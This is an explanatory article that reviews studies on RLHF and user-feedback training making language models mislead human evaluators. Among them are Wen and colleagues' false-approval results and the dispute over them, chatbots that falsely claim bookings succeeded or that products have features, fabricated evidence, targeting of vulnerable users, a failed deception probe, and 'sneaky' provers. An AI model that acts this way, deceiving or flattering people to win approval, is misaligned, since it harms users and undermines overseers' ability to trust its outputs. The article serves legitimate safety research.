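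A verdict on the reading task earned $3 if it was right and $1.50 if it was wrong. A programmer earned $9 for a right verdict given with certainty, $4 for a right verdict at 75% confidence, $2 for "unsure" or for a wrong verdict at 75%, and $1 for a wrong verdict given with certainty. Even a programmer who was guessing at random earned most by claiming certainty, an average of $5 against $3 for claiming 75% and $2 for "unsure". The researchers had wanted to discourage "unsure", and they warn against treating the confidence figures as probabilities. But a right rejection earned as much as a right approval, so the payments gave nobody a reason to be lenient.

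The same evaluators judged both models without knowing which had produced an output, and nobody saw the same question twice. Any fatigue or over-trust would have affected their verdicts on both models, so a difference between the models has to come mainly from the outputs. Most evaluators made more mistakes on the "after" models, as described below.

### Why the rate covers only questions both models got wrong

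As a model improves, it will mostly start to get the easier questions right, so its remaining errors will be on harder questions, where people are easier to fool. The false-approval rate could rise for that reason alone. Wen and colleagues avoided this by calculating the rate only on questions that both the "before" and "after" models got wrong. The comparison was even tighter on the reading task because it had only two options. When both models were wrong, evaluators saw different arguments for the same wrong answer.

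The researchers drew 250 questions for each comparison. Both models were right on 100 of them, both were wrong on another 100, and only one was right on the remaining 50. They then reweighted the verdicts to estimate approval and error rates for a typical batch of questions. The false-approval rate needs no reweighting, but it is based on only about 100 questions per comparison.

### Approval rose and the extra approvals went to wrong outputs

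| | Change in approval (points) | Share of verdicts that were mistaken | False-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In their abstract, Wen and colleagues report that false approval rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS, but these figures are percentage points. The QuALITY figure is for the task-specific reward, and the increase under the general reward was 23.5 points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted wrong reading answers 59% more often under the task-specific reward, and wrong programs 62% more often.

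If each of the roughly 100 questions had one verdict per model, sampling error would be about 13 points either way, so the rises are probably real but their exact size is uncertain. The researchers also checked that the result did not come from a few gullible people. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators under the task-specific reward, for 76% under the general reward, and for nine of the ten programmers. The average increase was statistically significant in each case, though only just for the programmers (p = 0.049).

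Evaluators were wrong 42.9% of the time before the model was trained with the task-specific reward and 58.5% of the time afterward, which is worse than chance. The earlier rate was already close to chance, as one would expect from people given three minutes for a text that takes fifteen minutes to read.

The approval and error figures also make it possible to work out where the extra approvals went. Add the number of approvals to the number of mistaken verdicts. A correct output always adds one to this sum, since the evaluator either approves it or makes a mistake by rejecting it. A wrong output adds two if the evaluator approves it and nothing otherwise. So

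share of outputs that are wrong and approved = (approval + error − correctness) / 2

Wen and colleagues report that correctness barely changed. If it did not change at all, the share of programs that were wrong but approved rose by about 14 points, while the share that were correct and approved stayed the same. Under the general reward, wrong but approved answers rose by about 8 points and correct and approved answers rose by about 1. Under the task-specific reward, wrong but approved answers rose by about 11 points and correct and approved answers fell by about 5.

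The evaluators approved hardly any more of the correct outputs, so the main change was a drop in their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. The same people judged both models without knowing which was which, so the most likely reason is that correct and incorrect outputs had come to look more alike.

### Were the evaluators paying less attention?

A vigilance-based account would predict that people check outputs less carefully when they look more polished. Wen and colleagues looked for signs of this but found that the programmers spent slightly longer on the "after" programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Their error rate still rose by 14 points.

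The evidence for the reading task is weaker. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both models, so the time they spent could not show whether their effort changed. Someone can also spend three minutes on a passage without looking anything up. After the model was trained, evaluators did mark more of its wrong answers as certainly right. For programs, the increase was mostly in verdicts at 75% confidence, which the researchers attributed to the programmers knowing how hard the problems were.

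### How wrong outputs got through

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but evaluators often found the "before" model's inventions irrelevant or nonsensical. One question was about what would happen if funds moved towards open-access journals. The "before" model gave a loose argument for the wrong answer, about publishers having more money to invest. The "after" model supported the same answer with what looked like a quotation from the passage, full of economic estimates. An evaluator commented that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." In other cases, the "after" model quoted only fragments of the passage that seemed to favour the wrong option.

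The "after" model also contradicted itself less. The "before" model sometimes started by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to spot. The "after" model defended one option throughout, and when its argument contained a false step, it tended to leave out the evidence that would have exposed it.

Evaluators usually checked programs by looking for lines likely to fail in unusual cases and by writing simple tests. One problem asked whether a booking clerk could give change to everyone in a queue. The "before" program looked up the banknotes of the previous two people without checking that there were two, and an evaluator noticed. The "after" program was also wrong, but it had no line like that and passed all five of the evaluator's tests.

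Wrong programs from the "after" model commonly passed all of the three to five tests that evaluators wrote, whereas wrong programs from the "before" model typically failed the first. The "after" programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity (a count of the separate paths through a program). In one pair, the "before" program passed 58.3% of the official tests and the "after" program only 26.8%. An evaluator easily found the mistake in the "before" program, because it was in a clearly separated function, but accepted the "after" program.

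The training reward explains much of this. It rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, which Wen and colleagues chose because evaluators write similar ones. A program that handles easy inputs and fails on hard ones therefore satisfies both the training rule and the evaluator. When evaluators put in extra effort, they wrote more easy tests.

### Training on true correctness instead

To test whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded actual correctness, which meant choosing the right option in the reading task and passing all the unit tests in programming. Evaluators judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false-approval rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards.

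Reinforcement learning itself therefore did not make the outputs misleading. The improvement in correctness is also a check on the training code, since a broken procedure would probably not have produced it. On programming, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated, so their judgement seems to have improved. On reading, however, the reward depended only on the chosen option, the arguments stayed unconvincing, and evaluators often answered "unsure". The low false-approval rate there partly reflects people who were not persuaded of anything, including correct answers.

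### A detector that failed

A developer might try to catch such errors by looking inside the model. Other researchers had done this with a "sleeper agent", a model they had deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Their probe measures how the model's internal activity differs between answering yes and answering no to a simple question, such as whether it is a helpful AI, and uses that difference to score other outputs. It separated the sleeper agent's flawed programs from its sound ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.3%, where guessing would score 50%.

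Wen and colleagues used a similar probe on their trained programming model, replaced its scoring step with a small neural network, and tried many settings. Even the best did little better than guessing. They conclude that detectors that work on deliberately built deception may not work on deception that emerges from training. The result also fits the idea that a model need not represent its subtle errors as errors, which would leave a probe nothing to find, but one method failing on one 7-billion-parameter model is weak evidence for that.

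### What the training code did

The critique began as an attempt to build on the study by using AI feedback in place of human feedback. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the original code for the reading task with the general reward. As in the original study, the reward model's score rose while accuracy slipped a little. But in each run the trained model gave one letter, either "A" or "B", about 98% of the time. Even the "before" model that the original team had released answered "B" to 88.5% of questions, which the team had not known.

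Chandna and colleagues traced the behaviour to a length limit in the code, which cut each passage off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage length. They gave GPT-4o the full and cut versions of each passage and asked whether the cut version still contained enough to settle the question. The answer was no for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. GPT-4o answered 95% and 92% of these questions correctly from the full text, so it was a reasonable judge of what they required. On most questions, then, the model could only guess, and giving the same letter every time works as well as any other way of guessing.

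The reward models had even less information, because during PPO both received only the question, the two options and the model's response, not the passage. The task-specific model had also been trained on examples without the passage. Neither could check an argument against the text, so an invented quotation could score as well as a real one. Chandna and colleagues think training could therefore improve only how convincing the arguments sounded.

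The cuts were less severe in the programming task. Problem descriptions were cut off after 384 tokens, which affected about 30% or 35% of them (the critique gives both figures). Programs were also limited to 384 tokens. The critics suspect that this limit favoured dense code, which would help explain why the "after" programs were hard to read. However, they did not rerun the programming experiment, and said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the effect there.

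The paper's description of its method doesn't mention the cuts. An appendix table lists the reward models' inputs as the question, options, answer and argument, without the passage. But the table also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, which did include part of it, so a reader could easily assume the list was abbreviated.

### The repaired run

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward with several changes. They gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model, so they replaced Llama-2-7B, which can process only 4,096 tokens at a time, with Llama-3.1-8B. They had the language model write out its reasoning before its answer, whereas the original training had asked for the answer first. They also told the reward model which quotations really appeared in the passage.

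This time the reward model's score and the accuracy rose together, but the critique gives inconsistent figures for accuracy. A note to the main text gives a rise from 49% to 72%, while the appendix gives a rise from 36% to 70%. Blind guessing on a question with two options gives 50%, so a start of 36% probably means that many responses contained no usable answer. The appendix does describe a temporary rise in unfinished responses early in training, when the model was learning the new format and sometimes ran out of space before answering. Counting those as wrong would lower the starting figure, though the critique does not give this as the reason for the discrepancy. On both accounts, the model finishes far above the roughly 50% that the original study reached.

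The critics also ran a version that kept the new model and the new format but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, which confirms that the full passage allowed the model to learn. But the pattern they define as reward hacking, in which the reward model's score rises while accuracy falls, disappeared even though the passages were still cut. This is hard to reconcile with their summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing passages. The new model or the new format must have mattered as well, and the critics did not test them separately.

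Wen and colleagues' definition also requires less than the claim under dispute. People must approve more outputs without a matching gain in correctness, but accuracy need not fall. A model whose accuracy stays at the level of guessing while its arguments become more convincing would qualify.

The critics acknowledge that they could rerun only a small part of the study. They repaired one of the three experiments, and each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days. They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often evaluators would accept the repaired model's wrong answers. They do not dispute the general argument that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they argue that the study gives little information about how strong the effect is when developers train in the usual way on annotators' ratings, rather than on reactions from a product's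 users.

### The original researchers' reply

The original researchers answered that they had designed their reward models to be flawed because they wanted to see how a model trained with flawed supervision affects human evaluators. They compared the work to a model organism, a simple species that biologists study in place of a more complicated one. They had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception, or explicitly rewarded deception. They argued that using a reward a model can exploit does not make a pipeline a deliberate attempt to produce bad behaviour, since nearly every reward in use can be exploited.

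They defended the cut passages by saying that popular training software, including the trlx library they had used, commonly truncates its inputs. The largest AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts, but many others cannot. They said the reward model that never saw the passage stood in for a person with limited time, who cannot check a long article for every answer. Earlier studies of how weak judges can supervise stronger models had also kept the passage from the judge. They accepted that people can disagree about where to draw the line between intended and unintended, but stood by their claim.

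The answer about time-limited people is partly convincing, since evaluators who can read only a fifth of a passage do miss most invented evidence. But it concerns the reward model and doesn't explain why the language model should not see the passage either. Preference training normally involves some people who cannot check an answer, but most developers would want to fix a setup in which the model never receives the material it has to answer questions about. The comparison with earlier studies is also incomplete because, as Chandna and colleagues point out, judges in the study that supplied the training labels had other help, including a tool that marked which quotations were genuine.

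The reply is fair about intent, since nobody told the model to mislead and the truncation was accidental. But the paper had said that the effect arises from "standard, innocuous practices", and had distinguished itself from earlier work that used deliberately flawed rewards. Calling the work a model organism afterwards, with flaws in the reward as an intended feature, gives up much of that distinction.

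### How much of the result survives

Neither side disputes the human measurements. Evaluators who did not know which model they were judging accepted more wrong outputs from the trained one, on the same questions and with about the same effort. This is direct evidence that training can make a model's errors harder to see even when the evaluators' condition has not changed, which the vigilance-based account does not predict. This evidence would hold even if every fault in the code had been deliberate.

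The dispute is about how often ordinary training produces such errors, and on the reading task the critique is persuasive. The cut passages left correctness stuck, which is when selection on approval does the most damage. In the repaired run, correct answers became available and training produced them. Accuracy did rise in the control that rewarded true correctness, but that doesn't undo this point, because a model that could answer one question in eight from the text it saw, and guessed the rest, would already reach about 56%.

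The critique gives good reason to expect fewer errors from the repaired model, but the repaired run did not measure how often people would approve the remaining ones. Suppose the repaired model's wrong answers fooled people as often as those of the original trained model, about 70% of the time. With 72 of 100 answers correct, about 20 errors would go undetected. If the study's rates held for all wrong answers, about 22 went undetected before the original training and 35 after it. The repaired model would then be slightly safer to rely on than the untrained one, even though each of its errors would be far more likely to get past an evaluator.

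The programming result has held up better. The model received at least 65% of the problem descriptions in full, and training on all the unit tests did improve correctness, which suggests that the length limits did not prevent learning. The result does depend on basing the reward on two easy tests. This closely matches what hurried people check, but a developer with a full set of tests would use them, and the control suggests that doing so removes most of the problem. The finding therefore applies best to work that has no thorough automatic check and that people review in a few minutes.

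The rises of 18 to 24 points are not an estimate for commercial systems. They come from two small models and 45 evaluators, and on the reading task from a setup that was close to ideal for producing the effect. Wen and colleagues acknowledge some of the limits. They tested only two kinds of task, did not compare more and less skilled evaluators, and asked only whether an output was right, when more detailed feedback might have been harder to exploit.

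### Later work

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the human study, with or without the repairs. The closest later experiment is *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), which trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to change a simulated listener's beliefs and rewarded only the result. The models became more persuasive and made more things up. In one set of test conversations with a stubborn listener, invented claims rose from about one to more than six per conversation after 100 training steps. By then, the models trained against a stubborn listener used false information almost every time, compared with 73% for those trained against a neutral one. Training against a listener who is harder to convince may therefore lead to more fabrication if the reward does not depend on accuracy. But the experiment explicitly rewarded persuasion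 and involved no human judges, so it cannot settle whether ordinary preference training raises people's false-approval rates.

Repeating the programming half of the original study would require no new training. Wen (2024) released the trained model as *MisleadLM-code*, and the version from before reinforcement learning is also available. A new group of programmers could judge outputs from both, ideally on the problems whose descriptions the model had received in full.

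## Other training experiments with human or simulated judges

When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, false approval rose much less. Other researchers have tried a wider range of rewards, including customer satisfaction, the result of a purchase, a user's thumbs-up and a small model's ability to check the work. None reported a false-approval rate for people, but they measured related outcomes, such as how often a chatbot makes false claims or how often people act on them.

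### Satisfaction at the end of a conversation

*RLHS* trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as chatbots that gave advice on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, a customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and can buy one of three products or none. The customer has to ask the chatbot, which sees a table of the products' features. The table sometimes leaves a feature unspecified. During training, a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, decided what to buy and chose the better of two conversations, with no ratings from people.

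The researchers also scored each purchase without relying on anyone's opinion. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the needed feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1. When the simulated customer judged conversations as soon as they ended, satisfaction kept rising during training while the average purchase score fell below zero, which is worse than if customers had bought nothing.

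Some of the same researchers then examined what these chatbots claimed. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced with indifference to truth, used 1,200 shopping scenarios, each in three versions. The cheapest product had the needed feature in one version and lacked it in another, and in the third the table did not specify whether it had the feature. Another language model classified what the chatbot claimed about that product. The share of Llama-3-8B's replies claiming that the product had the feature changed as follows.

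| What the chatbot's table showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Since the three versions were equally common, the table supported about 73% of the chatbot's positive claims before training and only 39% afterwards. A customer who already assumed a one-in-three chance for any product would have learned almost nothing from the chatbot's "yes" after training.

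This result bears on the dispute over the reading task, in which the model usually lacked the text it needed. In two of the three versions of the shopping task, the chatbot had the answer in front of it and only the judge lacked the information, yet training still moved the chatbot towards false claims. Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions to estimate how probable it considered each claim. They concluded that it had stopped reporting what it had about the products, more than it had become confused about them. But a simulated customer who cannot see the table cannot catch a false claim about it, so false approval was largely built into the setup.

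The chatbots also misled customers without saying anything false. Liang and colleagues call this paltering, as when an assistant praises a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. Before training, paltering was associated with a purchase score 0.49 lower, other things being equal. After training the gap was 0.89, larger than the 0.53 for unverified claims. Checking only for false statements would miss these replies, and people may not be much better at spotting them. Volunteers who labelled replies for paltering and three other kinds of misleading language agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would produce. The increase in misleading language was much smaller outside the shopping task, at roughly 4% to 10% on two broader sets of prompts, compared with 27% to 58% on shopping.

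### Ratings given after the purchase

*RLHS* addresses this by delaying the rating. After the simulated customer buys something, a language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution, before the judge compares the conversations. The chatbot can inflate the expectations behind a rating given at the end of the conversation, but it cannot change the television. The simulated outcomes may sometimes be wrong, but their errors do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so training does not reward the chatbot for causing them. With delayed ratings, satisfaction and the purchase score rose together.

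The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people recruited online. Each person used one version in one of ten shopping scenarios, asked it about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
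|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots equally well at the point when developers usually collect ratings. Their early ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback did not correlate significantly with how well the purchase turned out.

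The published figures also allow an estimate of how many people bought the wrong product. If w is the share who scored −1 and G is what the positive scores add to the average, then G − w = −0.16. The standard deviation is 0.87, so the average squared score is 0.87² + 0.16², or about 0.78. Wrong purchases contribute w to that figure, and positive scores contribute at most G, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 does not make it larger. Therefore w + G is at least 0.78, and w is at least 47%. A similar argument gives an upper limit of about 52%. For the chatbot trained on delayed ratings, the same calculation gives between 6% and 15%.

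About half of the people using the first chatbot therefore bought something that lacked the feature they had asked for, a more serious form of false approval than ticking a box. But the study did not include the chatbot from before training, so only the simulations show that training on immediate ratings made the chatbot worse. The participants also had little to check, since they could only choose from prepared questions and read prewritten replies.

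Delayed ratings can also miss bad advice. People who bought nothing received no new information, so they could not have found out whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. A similar kind of steering did emerge in another experiment, when researchers tried to stop a chatbot from lying.

### Filtering out the obvious lies

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one task the user asks for a booking, such as a flight, and the booking software returns an error that only the chatbot sees. Users tended to respond badly when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had not tried, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to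 New York in this weather. Lang and colleagues' installer, which hides its error messages, is an artificial example of the same incentive. In the chatbot experiment, a working language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, learned to respond to that incentive within a few rounds of training, despite its earlier safety training.

Williams and colleagues then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but it steered more users away from booking instead. As in the example of the 100 answers, when a filter removes one kind of error, training can favour another kind that the filter misses. Filtering reduced harmful behaviour in several other tasks, though no version of it worked best in every task.

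Adding conventional safety data to the training was less successful. Even when it made up three-quarters of the data, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in a task modelled on therapy. The trained models still scored better on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

### Errors fitted to a few users

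In the therapy task, some simulated users wanted encouragement for harmful wishes, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for giving it. Williams and colleagues reduced these users to as few as 2% of the total, and the chatbot still learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from details in their background descriptions, even when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

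The formula for preference training helps to explain why sensible ratings from 98% of users did not override those from the other 2%. It applies separately to each prompt, so an answer to one user competes only with other answers to that user. The sensible ratings dominate if the model can't tell the two groups apart, but if it can, they have little effect on the answers the 2% receive. Models trained with this mix of users scored the same as the original on the public tests, as one would expect of behaviour that appears only with particular people.

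An important difference between annotator feedback and user feedback is how much information the model has about its judge. A model normally has no information about which paid rater will judge its answer, so training on their ratings can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. User feedback comes with a conversation, and often with a profile, so the model's errors could be hardest to see for the person reading them, even though an average reader would notice them immediately.

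It is uncertain how far this applies to real products. Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to give ratings that a chatbot could exploit. They consider it plausible that a small minority of real people behave this way. Also, a user who approves of a chatbot encouraging a harmful wish is not judging whether an answer is correct, so this is not quite false approval. The booking task comes closer, but the researchers counted lies and evasions without testing whether people would believe them.

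### Training on changes in people's opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment with real people, though it studied persuasion. The researchers had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models about a political issue. They measured people's opinions before and after the conversation and compared the change with a control group.

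In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction, a form of best-of-N sampling. This increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points on open models, and the smallest open model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. The average gain on commercial models was only 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that commercial models' replies vary less, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

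On the open models, the selected replies also contained more factual claims, about one extra per conversation. The researchers used language models and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims across the experiments, and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. The reward model predicted only changes in opinion, so its score did not favour accuracy. The experiment shows accuracy falling when real people's reactions supply the reward. But participants never had to say which claims were true, so it doesn't show that people became worse at detecting errors. The researchers had also told the models to persuade participants, so it doesn't show that training on ordinary ratings would have the same effect.

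### Correct answers that people struggled to check

None of these rewards depended on the truth, at least until the outcome of a purchase revealed some of it. Rewarding correctness directly seems the obvious solution, and Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried it in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems with known answers, and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it worked through each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible.

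The researchers asked 75 contractors to judge solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. Every contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, and nobody worked for more than four hours, to limit fatigue and learning. The contractors were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in training, especially for problems that the model could not reliably solve. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions.

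This reward did not include anyone's approval, so selection on approval cannot explain the decline. The training took no account of the reader, which is closer to the automation Bainbridge described, where the operator could not follow the computer's decisions.

It is also unclear how much of the decline in accuracy came from false approval, because Kirchner and colleagues report only overall accuracy. With equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the overall error rate is the average of the false-approval rate and the share of correct solutions rejected. For example, if both started at 15% and the overall error rate doubled to 30%, the false-approval rate could have risen to 45%, or it could have stayed at 15% while contractors rejected 45% of the correct solutions. Confused contractors might well reject more solutions.

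### Training for a checker

To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model that writes solutions, the prover, alongside a much smaller model, the verifier, that judges whether they are correct. They wanted the verifier to accept the prover's correct solutions and reject every wrong solution that a similar model could write. This second property, soundness, means a false-approval rate of zero even when a model is trying to mislead the verifier.

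Training runs in rounds. The verifier learns from solutions labelled right or wrong according to the answer key. The prover then learns to write solutions that the verifier finds convincing, which must be correct when it plays a "helpful" role and wrong when it plays a "sneaky" one. The next verifier learns from these solutions as well, again with the correct labels. An error that fools one verifier therefore becomes a labelled example of an error for the next, whereas in ordinary preference training an error that gets past the rater counts as a success.

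Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. The contractors also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, which by the end were as easy to check as those from before training. The helpful prover kept about half of the accuracy gain that came from training for correctness alone. The method worked with a verifier about a thousandth of the prover's size. A verifier ten times smaller than that made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

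The sneaky prover's errors became more subtle. In one late solution, two flatmates need to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400. The solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, and so concludes that they need four gallons instead of three. The rest of the solution is correct. Contractors became less accurate on these solutions as the rounds progressed, as one would expect from training a model to get errors past a judge.

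However, this result comes from a pilot study with only ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected it, so changes in the contractors may partly explain the decline. The pilot also included solutions from a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier, the variant most like ordinary preference training. The contractors' accuracy on these solutions did not change significantly over three rounds. This is only weak evidence against the effect, because the pilot had the flaws described above and the verifier still received correct labels between rounds.

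Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution in a form that a small verifier can check. On a test of school mathematics, the translated solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained in the earlier way. Kim and Lee acknowledge that part of this gap may be because the single model had no room to reason before writing its proof.

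The translator has to keep the solver's answer, so 43 of every 100 solutions still support a wrong answer. Training penalises the translator for being especially convincing when the solver is wrong. Kim and Lee did not test the solutions on people, so it is unknown whether this penalty is enough to help human readers.

### Prevention and reversal

The effect depends on the training signal. The clearest evidence is the comparison of immediate and delayed ratings, where people made very different purchases even though the chatbots had the same starting model and training method. These experiments show that a different signal can prevent the harm, but not that it can reverse it. The delayed-rating chatbots were not misleading to begin with, and Kirchner and colleagues restarted the prover and verifier from their original versions in every round. None of the experiments tested whether new feedback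 makes errors visible again in a model that has already learned to mislead people. Kim and Lee's translator comes closest, because it reworks the output of a finished solver.

The successful remedies also relied on information the judge lacked when reading the output, either an answer key or the outcome of a purchase. A simulation can supply the outcome of buying a television whose resolution is known. For legal advice or a research summary, the outcome may take years to appear, and a simulation could be wrong in the same ways as the people whose ratings it replaces.

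## Evidence from released models

Wen, Kirchner and the other experimenters trained their own models, so they could change one reward and keep everything else the same. Companies change many things between releases, including a model's size, its training text and several kinds of further training. Comparing released models therefore reveals errors that people encountered in practice, but it seldom isolates the effect of preference training.

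### Wrong answers in place of non-answers

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models from 2020 to 2023. Ten belonged to OpenAI's GPT family, ten to Meta's LLaMA and twelve to BLOOM, from the open scientific project BigScience. Seventeen were "raw", meaning trained only to continue text. The other fifteen were "shaped up" by further training, such as practice at following instructions or RLHF.

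The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled anagrams, named the largest city within some distance of another, answered science questions and did tasks such as shortening an agenda. Zhou and colleagues worded each question 15 ways and sorted the roughly 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant responses are those that don't answer the question, including refusals, excuses and irrelevant text.

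The shaped-up models were right more often than the raw ones, but they were also wrong more often because they avoided fewer questions. GPT-4 avoided almost none. Zhou and colleagues measured this as the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct. They called a high share ultracrepidarianism, from an old word for giving opinions on things one knows nothing about.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a person checking the answers. Suppose a raw model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, while its shaped-up successor gets 55 right, avoids 5 and gets 40 wrong. If the checker accepts 34% of wrong answers in both cases, they approve about 7 errors from the raw model and about 14 from its successor. The false-approval rate is the same for both models because it leaves out non-answers, which nobody can mistake for correct ones.

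In Zhou and colleagues' study, many of the raw models' non-answers were text that nobody could have read as an answer to the question, rather than cases of a model declining because it lacked the knowledge. The result is often summed up as refusals giving way to wrong answers, which misses this distinction. The non-answers that remained in shaped-up models more often explained why the model could not answer, though not consistently.

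This pattern can arise without training on human approval. Six of the fifteen shaped-up models were versions of BLOOM that BigScience had trained on a mixture of tasks, without ratings, and Zhou and colleagues report that their observations hold for that family too. Among the raw models, wrong answers also became more common with size alone. Three pairs of LLaMA 2 models come closest to a controlled comparison, because the models in each pair share their initial training and Meta trained only one of them further as a chatbot. But that chatbot training combined RLHF with several kinds of safety training, so even these pairs don't show which step caused which effect.

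### The errors people overlooked

Zhou and colleagues also paid people, mostly non-experts recruited online, to mark the models' outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. The researchers looked for a range of difficulty in which people rarely mistook a wrong output for a correct one. They found it only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, which are easy to check because the letters either match or don't.

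The models failed more often on questions that people consider hard, but participants did not reject answers often enough to match. Zhou and colleagues concluded that people relied on the models too much. The vigilance-based account would predict this, since difficulty was a usable clue and people did not become suspicious enough. The results are grouped by difficulty, not by how each model was trained, so they don't show whether shaping up made any particular wrong answer more convincing. Futurism, a technology news site, reported that participants misjudged answers 10% to 40% of the time, but that range includes correct answers rejected as well as wrong answers accepted, so it is not a false-approval rate.

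### Newer models

The newest models in the comparison date from mid-2023, and Zhou and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering or use outside tools. No one seems to have published a rerun on current systems, so the evidence about them comes from narrower tests.

Zhou and colleagues complained that models failed on easy questions even as they mastered hard ones. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) took simple tests that models had supposedly mastered, removed mislabelled and ambiguous questions, and verified every remaining error by hand. Almost every leading model in early 2025 still made mistakes on almost every test, but much of the apparent unreliability had come from flaws in the tests. On one test, cleaning cut the average number of errors per model from 56.2 to 9.9.

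A wrong answer can also look helpful. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) examines what models do when a routine request rests on a false claim. The small open model Qwen3.5-9B complied without correcting the claim in 26 of 38 cases where it involved a nonexistent version of something, and in 26 of 48 where it involved a wrong date. Someone who doesn't know that the date is wrong gets finished work with no visible error.

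Models fail to challenge questionable claims more often when they have personal information about the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages in which an imaginary user makes a questionable claim, and counted how often models failed to challenge claims that needed correction. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised this rate by about 7 percentage points. This happened without retraining, so the text a model receives, as well as its training, can shift its errors towards the user's views.

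These tests counted models' errors with answer keys or AI graders. None asked people to judge the outputs, so the false-approval rate for current models is still unknown.

### What raters mark down

If raters dislike non-answers more than errors, preference training would favour the shift from non-answers to errors that Zhou and colleagues observed. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested what raters dislike. One group of crowdworkers looked for ten kinds of error in 900 responses, and another group rated the same responses from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating.

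Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most. Factual errors and misstatements of information in the request lowered them much less. This calculation counted only errors that the first group had noticed, so a small drop means that the second group either overlooked them or didn't mind them much. A reward model trained on such ratings would tend to score a plausible wrong answer above a refusal.

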